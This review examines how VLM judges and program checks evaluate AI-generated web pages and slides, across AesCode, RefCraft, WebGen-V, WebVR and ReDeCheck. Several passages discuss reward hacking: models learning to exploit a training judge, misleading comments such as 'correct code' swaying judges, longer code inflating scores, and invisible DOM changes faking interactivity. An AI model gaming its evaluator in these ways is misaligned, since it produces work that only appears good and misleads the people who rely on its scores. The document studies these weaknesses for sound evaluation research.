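Both trained models finished ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Overall, but half of that score is Rule, which comes from checks that were also training rewards. AesCode-32B leads GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points on Overall, with nearly all of the lead coming from Rule, and by only 0.7 points on Visual. The Rule gains have some value, since users lose content that runs off a fixed canvas, but Rule is a poor basis for comparing a model trained on these checks with one that wasn't.

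The gains on Visual, 31 points for the smaller model and 22 for the larger, are better evidence of improvement. The checklist isn't completely independent of the training rubric, because both use a VLM to assess matters such as overlap and alignment. Gao and colleagues don't name the VLM that answers the checklist. If it is GPT-5.5 again, the trained models may benefit from having learned its preferences.

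Results on other benchmarks suggest a real but smaller improvement. AesCode-32B beat the original 32-billion-parameter model on all 14 measures from three external benchmarks. On SlidesBench, its layout score rose from 2.12 to 2.49 out of 5, still below GPT-5.5's 2.85.

### What the program checks leave out

Some models do fairly well on Rule and badly on Visual. Without the reference picture, GPT-4o scored 69 on Rule and 34 on Visual, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71 and 59, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 67 and 24. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by contrast, had the lowest Rule score of the 18 models tested this way, 56, but the fourth-highest Visual score, 62. Across all 18, the published Rule and Visual scores have a rank correlation of 0.67, so the checks partly predict which models produce better-looking pages, but not well enough to replace a visual judgment.

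On one of GPT-5.5's pages, a band with a message covered part of a chart, but the chart received full credit because it existed, had the right data and was inside the canvas. In a similar example from *PrismaCoder*, a page's footer covered part of another section and cut off a button. The page passed all five checks of its code and received 78 out of 100 from a judge that gave one overall score, but it passed only one of five visual checks. A model had answered the code checks by reading the source, so a program that compared element boxes might have caught the overlap.

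The strongest evidence comes from training the 8-billion-parameter model with different rewards. All versions below started from the same demonstrations, and all used GDPO except where marked in the table.

| Rewards in reinforcement learning | Rule | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| None (demonstrations only) | 79.28 | 65.86 |
| Execution, text, boundary, table and chart | 90.47 | 66.59 |
| All six checks | 91.03 | 68.12 |
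| Six checks and one overall VLM score | 89.20 | 68.91 |
| Six checks and CLIP similarity to the reference | 89.14 | 70.49 |
| Six checks and questions written without a graph | 90.05 | 72.61 |
| Six checks and questions written from the graph | 90.07 | 75.80 |
| The same seven rewards with GRPO | 90.32 | 70.68 |

The first four checks raised the Rule score by 11 points and the Visual score by less than one. The layout and whitespace checks added another 1.5 points to Visual, and the graph-based questions added 7.7 more. The questions hardly affected Rule, so appearance improved with little loss of correctness.

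Adding one overall VLM score to the six checks gained only 0.8 points, much less than adding the questions did. This agrees with the weak results for overall scores in AeSlides. A questionnaire may have an advantage on a test that is also a questionnaire, but that can't explain the 3.2-point gap between the two sets of questions. The graph seems to help GPT-5.5 write better questions. Normalizing the channels separately was also important, since GRPO scored 5.1 Visual points lower with the same rewards. These comparisons average three generated pages per prompt, but Gao and colleagues don't report repeating the training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

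No version combines the questions with fewer checks, so the table doesn't show how much the checks matter when the questions are also used. A separate experiment by Gao and colleagues gives a partial answer. They trained the same model to reproduce target images, without any program checks. Training on demonstrations of this task lowered the model's table and chart score from 42 to 10, as it began drawing charts as static shapes instead of using ECharts. Reinforcement learning left the score at 10 when the reward was CLIP similarity, and raised it only to 15 when the reward was an overall VLM score. These rewards didn't cause the fall, but they did little to reverse it, because a drawing of a chart can look just like a working one.

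The reference picture seems to matter more during training than afterwards. Without it at test time, AesCode-8B lost 1.0 Visual point, while GPT-5.5 lost 10.0 and the untrained model 19.6. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to plan a page visually. It may also have learned to rely on a few layouts that suit many prompts, but they don't report how varied the model's pages are.

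### Agreement with people

In a blind study with 52 participants, Gao and colleagues checked 150 of the VLM's answers to training questions and 150 to checklist questions. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer matched the VLM's in 89.3% of the training cases and 93.3% of the checklist cases. These figures aren't corrected for chance. If people and the VLM each pass 85% of pages on a typical question, they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, and 89.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.58.

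Participants also compared pairs of pages made for the same prompt. They preferred the page with the higher Visual score in 81% of comparisons, counting ties as half. This fell to 67% when the scores were less than 5 points apart and rose to 94% when they were at least 15 points apart. Close pairs matter most for reinforcement learning. However, these figures are for the test checklist, and Gao and colleagues don't report how well the training rubric ranks pages.

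Appearance ratings support the claim that AesCode-32B has caught up with GPT-5.5. Its pages scored 0.15 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.03, which is within the half-point margin set in advance. Participants also judged that its pages met slightly more of the content requirements (86.5% versus 83.5%).

The study doesn't directly test whether the model learned to exploit the VLM. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a suitable method, which scores the same answers with the same rubric twice, once with the training judge and once with a panel of three models from different companies. The panel counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree that it is. If the training judge's scores rise but the panel's don't, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge. AesCode's training curves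 show similar rewards on familiar and new prompts, but an exploit that works on both could produce the same curves.

### Faults that remained

Training helped most with faults that have their own reward channel. Severe boundary faults appeared in at least two of three attempts for 4.3% of AesCode-32B's prompts, compared with 34.7% for GPT-5.5. AesCode-32B did worse on the 30 prompts that called for meaningful icons, where its icons failed repeatedly on 23.3% of prompts, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.5. The rubric covers whether an icon is present and in the right place, but not whether it looks like a camera or a phone, because the reference picture might show something else there.

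Timelines and hierarchies were also difficult. On 46 prompts that required one, AesCode-32B's pages passed 95% of the questions about relations between two elements but only 75% of those about whether the whole structure was coherent. GPT-5.5 passed 87% of the whole-structure questions. In one failure, all five links of a chain were present, but a single error in a shared drawing rule had removed every vertical line. The whole structure accounts for only one of about 14 answers in the reward, and a "no" doesn't show which line is missing.

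AesCode's renderer records the DOM, computed styles and bounding boxes of every page. The programs use this information, but the VLM receives only the screenshot and the questions. It therefore has to estimate from the image whether two elements overlap, even though the renderer has already recorded their bounding boxes.

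## RefCraft: giving browser measurements to the judge with the screenshots

In *RefCraft*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a judge that receives browser measurements along with the screenshots. RefCraft is a benchmark of 300 tasks, published in October 2026. In each task, a coding agent builds a web page from a written request and screenshots of one to five existing pages. A request might ask for the colours of one page and the layout of another, but reject the dark background of a third. The agent can render its page, look at it and revise it before submitting a single HTML file.

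Many different pages could satisfy such a request, so unlike in WebRenderBench, there is no target page to compare elements with. Instead, each task has a hidden list of about 40 requirements, called keypoints. A program uses the plan behind the request to write the requirements about the reference pages, such as "copy this palette" or "avoid that one". Claude Opus 5 adds requirements for content and functions, GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the list, and ten web-development experts revise it.

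### Collecting the evidence

The evaluator opens the finished page in Chromium at 1,920 by 1,080 px and runs a capture script written for that task. The script scrolls, hovers, clicks and types to bring up the states that the requirements mention, such as an open menu or a submitted form. It plans at most eight of these states, tries up to four possible controls for each requirement and allows 900 ms for the page to react.

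A fixed script makes the evidence repeatable. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* notes that a judge told only to "test the login function" behaves unpredictably, so its scores aren't reproducible. But a script can miss things a person would find. If a panel takes 1.2 seconds to open, the screenshot may show it still closed, which makes a working button look broken.

The evaluator also measures the page at widths of 1,280, 768 and 390 px and tests it with awkward content. It empties lists or fills them with 300 rows, and it inserts emoji, Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, and an unbroken 80-character string. The string can reveal a weakness that an ordinary screenshot wouldn't. At about 8 px per character, it is 640 px wide, so it will run off a phone screen unless the page's CSS lets it break.

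The table lists the main measurements. The last column gives questions that each one would usually leave open.

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in pixels | Whether content is too wide for the window | Whether a user loses anything important |
| Node counts | How many elements of a kind exist | Whether they are visible |
| Dominant colours | Exact colour values | Which part of the page has each colour |
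| Font families | Which fonts the page uses or requests | Whether the lettering suits the design |
| Contrast | Whether text stands out from a plain background | Whether it is readable over a photograph |
| DOM changes after a click | Whether a control does anything | Whether it does the right thing |
| Anchor landings | Whether menu links jump to a place on the page | Whether it is the right place |
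| Number changes during loading | Whether figures count up as the page opens | Whether the final figures are correct |

The published list omits the bounding boxes of individual elements, the gaps between them and their overlaps, so it wouldn't help with the two overlapping cards. The cards fit inside the window, so the page has no overflow, and the node count is correct. The VLM would have to notice the 20 px overlap in the screenshot. RefCraft keeps the judge's prompt short mostly by summarizing the whole page, but the summaries leave out the relations between elements that the AeSlides and AesCode checks measure.

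### Why the judge doesn't see the code

Wang and colleagues withhold the page's HTML, CSS and JavaScript from the VLM judge because the code could contain a claim such as "the reference color scheme has been fully followed", and the judge might treat it as true.

Experiments on ordinary code support this worry. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether solutions to programming problems were correct, then added the comment "correct code" to the same solutions. With the comment, GPT-4o recognised 44% of wrong JavaScript solutions as wrong, down from 57%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 57%, down from 73%. Large amounts of useless code had a similar effect. Adding eight functions that the program never called reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on wrong Python solutions from 64% to 47%. These models are old, but *Bias in the Loop* (2026)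 also found that cues in the prompt changed judges' decisions about identical code.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports similar evidence from front-end training. Models trained against judges that used code and fixed screenshots learned to write ever longer CSS and JavaScript, which raised their scores. When the team switched to a judge that scores recordings of the page in use, output length stayed stable and test scores were higher, although this judge could still read the code. So hiding the code may not be essential if the judge scores what the page does.

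Other benchmarks do let the judge read code. *VideoVIBE* (2026) treats a video of the page in use as the main evidence and doesn't let the judge overturn an answer on the basis of code alone. *WebCompass* (2026) gives the judge code, logs and screenshots for editing and repair tasks, where the judge also assesses the change to the code.

Hiding the code doesn't make the evidence tamper-proof, because that code still produces the measurements. For example, a button that changes only an invisible attribute still changes the DOM. This weakness matters less in a benchmark with hidden requirements than it would in training, where a model could learn such a trick by trial and error.

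### Two requirements from measurement to verdict

A program decides 1,540 of RefCraft's 12,082 scored requirements (12.7%), or about five per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the VLM judge, decides the other 10,542, or about 35 per task. Wang and colleagues prefer the program wherever it is reliable, because VLM judges can be too lenient. The VLM probably decides most requirements because it is hard to write rules for pages with unknown code. For example, a program can easily compare four link labels with the required ones, but it must first identify which element is the navigation bar.

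One task asks for a page where boat owners can choose repairs and get a quote, without sideways overflow on a phone. For a requirement like this, the evaluator narrows the window to 390 px and measures how far the content sticks out. If the booking form is 430 px wide, it overflows by 40 px, so the program fails the requirement and gives it 0 points. If nothing sticks out, the requirement earns 100 points, and there is no partial credit.

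The repair quote must also change with the owner's choices. On GPT-6 Astra's page, removing the hull repair lowered the quote from $880 to $352. A count of DOM changes would show that the click did something, but it wouldn't distinguish this drop from a rise to $1,200. For that, a judge needs to see the prices and understand the request.

The VLM handles requirements in groups of five but rates each one separately. It receives the request, the reason for each requirement, the measurements, the reference screenshots and up to ten main views of the page, plus a few views at narrow widths and with awkward content. Before rating anything, it must write down the required value, the observed value and the difference between them. If it can't find the observed value in the evidence, it must write "cannot confirm".

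Examples in the judge's instructions together show one check of a colour requirement. The required value is #1a2340, a dark navy from the header in a reference screenshot. The observed value is #4a90d9, a medium blue that comes first in the browser's list of background colours by area. The stated difference is "similar hue but brightness differs by about 40%". That is about right, since the colours have hues of 226 and 211 degrees on the colour wheel and lightness values of 18% and 57%.

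The judge then chooses a rating from 0 to 3. A clearly mismatched attribute gets 0, while the right colour family with different values gets 1. Navy and medium blue fit both descriptions, so the requirement could earn 0 or 33 points. With the measurement, the judge doesn't have to estimate the page's colour, but it still has to decide how much the difference matters.

The judge may also have to work out which colour in the list belongs to the header. If the header is 80 px high and the rest of the page is white, white will probably come first, and the judge must use the screenshot to find the header's entry. This uses both kinds of evidence well, because the judge identifies the element from the image and gets the value from the browser.

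The measurements help the judge less with spacing. A rating of 2 allows a difference of only 1 or 2 px, but the published measurements don't include gaps. The judge would have to see such differences in the screenshots, and in *ScreenProof*, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol usually missed letter-spacing changes of about that size.

### Taking the minimum

RefCraft combines the verdicts into three scores from 0 to 100. A VLM rating of r counts as 100r/3.

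- B, the keypoint score, is the average over all requirements.
- C, the core-function score, is the completion rate of the worst essential function. Rendering at all counts as one of these functions.
- R, the reference-following score, averages the requirements about the reference pages, first within groups and then across them.

The score for the task is the smallest of the three:

S = min(B, C, R)

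Suppose a page has 40 requirements. The program checks five of them, and the page passes them all. The VLM rates the other 35, giving 20 of them a 3, ten a 2 and five a 0. Then B = (500 + 2,000 + 667) / 40 = 79. If R is 60 and everything essential works, the page scores 60. If its main function fails completely, it scores 0. This rule is attractive because a serious fault would hardly change an average over 40 requirements. For example, one of Grok 4.6's pages was a music sequencer that followed the reference pages but lost the user's edits on saving.

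Wang and colleagues tested nine models. The scores below are averages over the tasks. RefCraft takes the minimum of the three scores on each task before averaging, so a model's overall score can be lower than all three of its averages.

| Model | Overall | Keypoints (B) | Core function (C) | References (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.1 | 75.7 | 94.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.0 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 62.6 |
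| Grok 4.6 | 48.8 | 73.0 | 81.2 | 66.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.6 | 72.7 | 85.0 | 61.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 61.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 42.6 | 71.2 | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.1 | 71.2 | 71.7 | 53.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.1 | 69.0 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 61.5 | 33.4 | 65.0 |

The minimum rule widens the gaps between the models' scores but doesn't change their order, since ranking them by B alone gives the same result. The overall ranking is close to the ranking for core function (rank correlation 0.92) and almost unrelated to the ranking for following references (0.13), even though RefCraft is meant to test reference use. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the second-best reference score but ranks last because its pages so often don't work.

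When a VLM gave each page one overall rating instead, scores were 42.3 points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that overall ratings overlook failures but acknowledge that the scoring rule also changed. That change probably had a large effect. Across the nine models, B averages 71 and the overall score averages 41, so averaging the same verdicts instead of taking their minimum raises the score by about 30 points.

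The rating scale may also keep scores down. A rating of 3 requires a perfect match that the judge can check value by value. If such a check is impossible, a page with no visible deviation gets only 2. The judge can check a colour this way, but probably can't check a "welcoming tone". If the judge follows its instructions, requirements like tone can earn no more than 67 points. The models averaged 92 for palette and 59 for overall visual character, and the scale may explain some of that gap.

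Another drawback of using the minimum as a training reward is that two pages with the same lowest score would tie, however much they differ elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues compared the models in pairs, 20 to 46% of tasks ended in a tie. They don't say how many of these ties came from the minimum rule, but frequent ties would leave GRPO with less to learn from.

### Agreement with people and between judges

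Ten web-development experts independently rated 100 of the pages. Wang and colleagues compared RefCraft's verdicts with the experts' median rating using a weighted kappa, which counts ratings of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 0 and 3. They measured agreement among the experts with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that works with any number of raters.

| Requirements | RefCraft and expert median | Agreement among experts |
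|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Visual attributes | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Interaction | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Visual style | 0.47 | 0.65 |

RefCraft agrees with the experts fairly well, but probably less well than another expert would. The median of ten ratings is steadier than a single expert's rating, so a judge as good as an expert should agree with the median more closely than the experts agree with one another. RefCraft's agreement with the median is lower than that in every row, though the two statistics aren't strictly comparable.

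The gap is smallest for visual attributes. This may be because exact values for colours and fonts help the judge, but attributes are also the easiest for people to agree on. The lower figure for interaction is more surprising, because the browser tests controls directly. Perhaps the script doesn't always reach the state that an expert would examine. The figures combine the program's verdicts with the VLM's, and there are none for a VLM without measurements, so we can't tell from them how much the measurements contributed.

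RefCraft's ranking of models has a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with Arena's leaderboard for building web pages from images. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, people on Arena compare two working pages and vote on function, usability and design. The correlation covers at most nine models, and perhaps fewer, since nine untied ranks can't produce 0.89. It doesn't favor the minimum rule over the keypoint average, because both put the models in the same order.

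The choice of VLM seems to make little difference to the overall pattern of scores across the nine models. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 rescore pages from 32 tasks using the same evidence as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three judges produced similar patterns. Three runs with Gemini had correlations of up to 0.92 with one another. Gemini was also one of the models under test, but it came last, which is some reassurance that it didn't strongly favour its own pages. These checks don't test whether the judge can rank several attempts by one model at the same page.

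### Taking the measurements away

Wang and colleagues also had the judge score the same pages from screenshots alone, without the measurements or the action traces, which record what the script did and what happened next. Without this information, the judge often couldn't reach a verdict.

| | With all evidence | Screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved core cases, of 918 | 26 (3%) | 437 (48%) |
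| Unresolved keypoints, of 7,608 | 15 (0.2%) | 1,987 (26%) |

Despite this, the overall score fell by only 4.6 points. If every unresolved core case had counted as a failure, many pages would have scored zero and the score would have fallen much further. Most of these cases must therefore have been left out of the calculation or received some credit. But leaving them out can't explain the fall, because removing core functions can't lower the minimum score among them. Perhaps some unresolved requirements did count against the pages, or the judge gave lower ratings when it had less evidence.

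Whatever the cause, an average score can stay stable even when coverage drops sharply. That would be dangerous in a reward, because a model trained on the screenshot-only score could break functions that the judge couldn't check. The AeSlides model similarly got worse on whichever metric Pan and colleagues left out.

The experiment shows that screenshots aren't enough for this set of requirements, but it reveals little about the value of geometry, because many of the core cases concern interaction. A screenshot of a confirmation message doesn't show whether the user's click produced it, and an action trace could show that without any layout measurements.

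Some of the other losses were unavoidable. If the 7,608 keypoints have the same mix as the whole benchmark, about 970 of them are assigned to the program, which can't check them without the measurements. These could account for nearly half of the 1,987 unresolved keypoints. The remaining thousand or so would be about 15% of the keypoints assigned to the VLM, and some of those would need the action traces rather than the measurements.

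An unresolved requirement also isn't a wrong verdict. A judge that writes "cannot confirm" when it lacks evidence does better than the judges in *ScreenProof* that reported faults on clean pages. The judge did give verdicts on the remaining 74% of keypoints from screenshots alone, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether those verdicts agreed with the experts less often than verdicts based on all the evidence.

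To isolate the value of layout measurements, researchers would have to give a judge the same screenshots and action traces twice, once with element boxes and gaps and once without, then compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. WebGen-V, another benchmark for generated web pages, allows a related comparison of a judge's verdicts before and after structured page data is added to the image.

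## WebGen-V: does structured page data improve a judge that already has the image?

*WebGen-V Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that examines a web page section by section. Like RefCraft's judge, it has no target page for comparison, so it assesses whether the design works using only the request and the page itself.

A program opens the page in a browser, finds containers more than 50 px high, merges any whose boxes intersect, and takes a cropped screenshot of each resulting section. In the formal definition, the program then produces five kinds of data for a page W:

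Z(W) = {S, T, I, M, B}

S is the ordered list of sections, T the text, I the images, M the metadata on colours and fonts, and B the bounding boxes. The example record for a section holds much less than these five components, which together look like the evidence a hybrid judge needs. It has the section's number and type, its headings, body text, bullet points, links and HTML, the names of its image files, and the location of its screenshot. It has no coordinates, gaps or computed styles. The HTML may include inline styles, but not the sizes and positions that result from them.

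The judge, GPT-5, receives the request, then each section's screenshot followed by its "structured text". Wang and colleagues also mention metadata in this input, so some colours or fonts may reach the judge, but neither the example record nor the prompt template shows any. GPT-5 rates every section from 1 to 5 on nine metrics, including readability, overlap, alignment and spacing, and a section with a visible flaw can get at most 3.

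So the program uses geometry to divide the page into crops but apparently doesn't pass that geometry to GPT-5. If the two cards that overlap by 20 px were separate sections, the program would detect that their boxes intersect and put both cards in one crop, but GPT-5 would still have to detect the overlap from the image.

### Finding inserted faults

To test the judge, the researchers inserted faults into web pages and recorded where they were. Text faults changed the size, colour or readability of type, layout faults changed spacing, alignment or position, and media faults resized or stretched images and videos. For every section, the judge classified each category as degraded or clean. The researchers compared this judge with a more common arrangement, in which GPT-5 receives one full-page screenshot and the page's complete HTML.

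| Kind of fault | F1, full page and HTML | F1, section crops and text |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Layout | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Media | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.78 |

This is a large improvement, with both precision and recall rising in every category. But the two arrangements differ in cropping as well as structure. Suppose a page is 1,440 px wide and 8,000 px high, and the model shrinks images to at most 2,000 px on the longer side. Gaps of 16 and 24 px become 4 and 6 px in the full-page screenshot, while a crop 800 px high keeps them at full size. Cropping alone could therefore explain much of the gain.

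The baseline had other handicaps. It had to work out the section boundaries from the HTML, so it could have found a fault but assigned it to the wrong section. Its prompt also included an instruction to examine each section "using its dedicated screenshot", although it had only one screenshot of the whole page. However, it had more code than the structured judge. Almost everything in the extracted text is also in the full HTML, so if the extracted text helped, it probably did so by removing clutter and showing which words belong to which picture.

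Wang and colleagues call their judge a faithful proxy for human judgment, but they tested it against labels that mark where someone changed the page, not what people noticed. They also don't say how many pages or faults the test contains.

### Cropping and structure

A second experiment comes closer to separating the effects of the two changes. The judge received either section crops or a full-page screenshot, each with or without the structured text. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its pages once using the judge's feedback, and the researchers measured how much the scores improved rather than how accurate the judge was.

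With only a full-page screenshot, some scores got worse, including those for image proportions and for matching images to text. Adding the structured text produced moderate gains. Crops with text gave the largest gains on all metrics, especially readability, media position and spacing. Cropping itself helps, since a full-page screenshot with the same text did worse, particularly on alignment and image proportions. The text seems to help too, because crops with text did better than crops alone. This last comparison is the most relevant to a hybrid judge, but the researchers show its results in a chart and don't discuss the size of the difference.

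Their table of results compares only the two complete arrangements. It gives the average number of low scores per page, so lower is better.

| Page generator and feedback | Readability | Media position | Spacing | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, before revision | 0.43 | 1.14 | 3.16 | 3.82 |
| Full page and HTML | 0.33 | 1.29 | 3.12 | 3.92 |
| Section crops and text | 0.24 | 0.84 | 2.98 | 3.80 |
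| GPT-5, before revision | 0.47 | 1.49 | 5.30 | 6.12 |
| Full page and HTML | 0.51 | 1.24 | 4.94 | 5.93 |
| Section crops and text | 0.44 | 0.72 | 4.91 | 5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before revision | 0.50 | 1.05 | 3.22 | 3.82 |
| Full page and HTML | 0.51 | 0.97 | 3.23 | 3.70 |
| Section crops and text | 0.41 | 0.94 | 2.88 | 3.63 |

Crops and text led to fewer low scores than the full page in all 12 comparisons, but the advantage varied. For media position, it was 42% with GPT-5, 35% with Claude and 3% with Gemini. For alignment, it was 2 to 3% with all three models. This roughly fits what the structured text contains. It lists the images in each section, which makes a misplaced image easy to identify, but it doesn't record that one card starts at x = 160 and the next at x = 163. The generators may also be bad at fixing alignment, or the judge may flag alignment that is fine.

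No human ratings help decide between these explanations. GPT-5 seems to have supplied the final scores as well as the feedback, so a revision could score higher by addressing that feedback without looking any better to a user.

Cropping also hides some faults. If one section's heading starts at x = 160 and the next section's starts at x = 176, each crop can look fine by itself. A judge with both coordinates could see the 16 px difference without seeing both headings in one image. Models can also handle only a limited number of crops. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 could handle about 50 images, while the Gemini and Claude models of the time began to degrade beyond 30.

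### Adding code to a recording

*WebVR* (Dai, Lai et al., 2026) did compare its judge with people. In this benchmark, models recreate a web page from a video of it, and the judge can see a recording of the new page, its HTML, or both. In 50 cases, five interface experts chose which of two pages was closer to the original video. The table shows how often, on average, three VLM judges agreed with the experts. The rubric has between 32 and 248 yes-or-no questions per page, each about a single visible property.

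| Evidence | Agreement without rubric | Agreement with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video only | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

With the rubric, adding code to the video raised the number of matching verdicts from 119 to 130 out of 150. Without the rubric, adding code lowered the number from 100 to 96. This may be because precise questions, such as whether a heading is centred, direct the judge to the relevant part of the code. Without such questions, the judge has a long file and little guidance on what to look for.

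The differences are too small to be conclusive. Two of the three judges gained five cases each from the code, and the third gained one. Even if a judge's other 45 verdicts stayed the same, five changes in the right direction would give a p-value of 0.06. With the rubric, video alone beat code alone by only four verdicts out of 150.

The code in this experiment is also raw HTML, which a judge can misread in ways that browser measurements would prevent. Dai and colleagues note that a judge that sees only the code may give a high score to a page that renders blank. Their results therefore show that a second kind of evidence can help a judge with specific questions, but not what box positions would add.

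### When more evidence doesn't help

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of structured data, the accessibility tree, which is the description of the interface that software provides for screen readers and similar tools. Its judges decide whether an AI agent has completed a task in an office program, and they can inspect the program's final state through a screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both.

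The best input depended on the program. The judge did best with both sources in Excel and with the screenshot alone in Word. In PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as both together. Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra input can add noise and redundancy that distract the judge. Another possible reason is that a tree gives the exact text of a spreadsheet cell, while many Word tasks concern formatting that is easier to see in a screenshot.

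Their Word set has only 24 task attempts, though, and the Excel and PowerPoint sets have 38 and 42. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini's F1 on the Word tasks had a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 84 over three runs. With an interval that wide, differences between programs could easily be chance, so the result is a reason to test each combination rather than proof that trees harm judges of Word documents.

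A judge can also misread the evidence it has. When DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the office tasks, 60 to 67% of its failures came from misinterpreting tool output. A list of boxes could cause similar errors. If a card runs from x = 280 to 580 and its neighbour ends at x = 300, the judge has to subtract in the right order to see an overlap rather than a gap.

Structured data can also change ratings without making them more accurate. Sadi, Naeem and colleagues (2026), in *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality*, had three open models rate 15,000 Android screens, once from a screenshot and once from a list of up to 25 elements that gave each element's type and text but not its position. On the 5,365 screens whose elements all fitted in the list, ratings correlated more strongly with the number of elements when the model had the list instead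 of the screenshot. The average strength of the correlation was 0.37 with the list and 0.04 with the screenshot for one model, and 0.29 and 0.06 for another.

A long list may have made a screen seem crowded even if it didn't look crowded. Sadi and colleagues had no human ratings, so they can't say which version was closer to what a user would think. They also never gave a model the list and the screenshot together.

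### Coordinates as the only difference

*GUI-Lens* (2026) provides the closest test of coordinates themselves, though its task is finding an element on a screen rather than judging a layout. The system crops the screenshot in steps, gives the model coordinates from an element detector, and checks the proposed location. On 300 examples, removing the cropping lowered results the most for all three models tested. Removing the coordinates significantly lowered results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M3, but changed GPT-5.5's result by 1.0 point, or about three examples, which wasn't significant.

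This supports the suspicion that much of the gain in WebGen-V came from cropping. Strong models may still find coordinates useful when judging, though. A model can click the right button without knowing its edges to the pixel, but when it judges a page, the only fault may be an 8 px difference between two gaps. The coordinates were also a detector's estimates from the same image, whereas a browser would supply information that the image may not show clearly.

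As with RefCraft, isolating the value of geometry requires running the same judge on the same crops with and without element boxes and gaps, and scoring both runs against human fault labels. None of the studies above does this. WebGen-V's accuracy test changes the crops and the text together, WebVR adds code, and *GUI-Lens* doesn't ask for a verdict on the layout. The RefCraft test by Wang, Fang and colleagues removed action traces along with the measurements.

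Some of the necessary parts already exist. *GUITestScape* (2026) gives its layout-fault judge an XML description of the screen to supplement the screenshot. Deleting the whole description would remove more than geometry, but *Figma2Code* (2026) has a cleaner method. In a test of models that turn design files into code, it deletes every position, width, bounding box and transform from the file's data and keeps the other properties. The same filter would work on a judge's prompt.

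The pages from *ScreenProof* would be a good starting point because they include clean pages and hard negatives, and because a browser can measure the ones generated from HTML. People would still have to confirm the faults. Sun and colleagues score the boxes that a judge draws, so a judge with the element boxes in its prompt could copy one exactly and score higher without noticing more faults. To avoid this, both versions of the judge should choose from the same numbered elements instead of drawing boxes.

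If the judge is to be used as a reward, the experiment should also include several attempts at the same page and have people choose the better of two. In a pilot for *Cookie-Bench* (2026), raters found such comparisons easier than giving absolute scores. The hard negatives would be at least as important as the faults, because a judge given a prompt stating that two cards overlap by 20 px may find more real collisions but may also start to report every hand of cards that a designer fanned out on purpose.

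## ReDeCheck, Viser and XCompat: layout faults in the DOM that no user can see

A judge can measure an overlap correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. The designer may have wanted the overlap, or the overlapping parts of the boxes may be empty, so that a user sees no overlap. Web testing researchers studied the second problem years before AI judges existed, while building tools to check whether a page still works in a narrower window.

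Rules that use only coordinates can be very inaccurate. *Nighthawk* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested some on 100 screenshots of Android apps, half of which had display faults. One rule flagged any two components whose coordinates intersected, and similar rules covered overlapping text and missing values. Precision was 0.32 and recall 0.36. If these figures are for whole screenshots, flagging every screenshot would have given a precision of 0.50. Some of the false alarms came from toolbars and dialogs that float above the page on purpose.

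### Comparing a page with itself

*Automated Layout Failure Detection for Responsive Web Pages Without an Explicit Oracle* (Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2017) introduced ReDeCheck, which avoids some of these errors by comparing a page with itself at different window widths. The tool opens the page at widths from 320 to 1,400 px in steps of 60 px, and also at each width where the page's CSS switches to other rules. At each width, it reads the bounding boxes from the DOM and records which elements contain, overlap or stand beside one another. If the layout differs between two neighbouring widths, it searches between them for the exact width where the layout changes.

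The result is a graph in which every relation has a range of widths. For example, one panel might be above another from 320 to 767 px and to its left from 768 to 1,400 px. ReDeCheck searches this graph for five kinds of fault:

- In a collision, two elements overlap but are separate when the window is 1 px wider.
- In an element protrusion, an element sticks out of a container that held it when the window was 1 px wider.
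- In a viewport protrusion, an element sticks out of the page itself.
- In a small-range fault, an arrangement appears for only a few pixels of width, often because two sets of CSS rules apply at once by mistake.
- In a wrapping fault, an element drops out of its row onto a new line.

ReDeCheck doesn't report a hand of cards that overlaps at every width, so it needs no list of exceptions for such designs. But it also misses two cards that overlap by mistake at every width. Walsh and colleagues argue that a developer would easily notice such a fault. That is reasonable for a tool that helps developers, but nobody looks at most of the pages a model writes during training.

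They ran ReDeCheck on 26 live websites and classified its reports by hand. The first author did the classification and the third reviewed it.

| Kind of fault | Visible fault | Real in the DOM but not visible | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| Element protrusion | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| Viewport protrusion | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Small-range | 152 | 0 | 43 |
| Wrapping | 10 | 0 | 5 |

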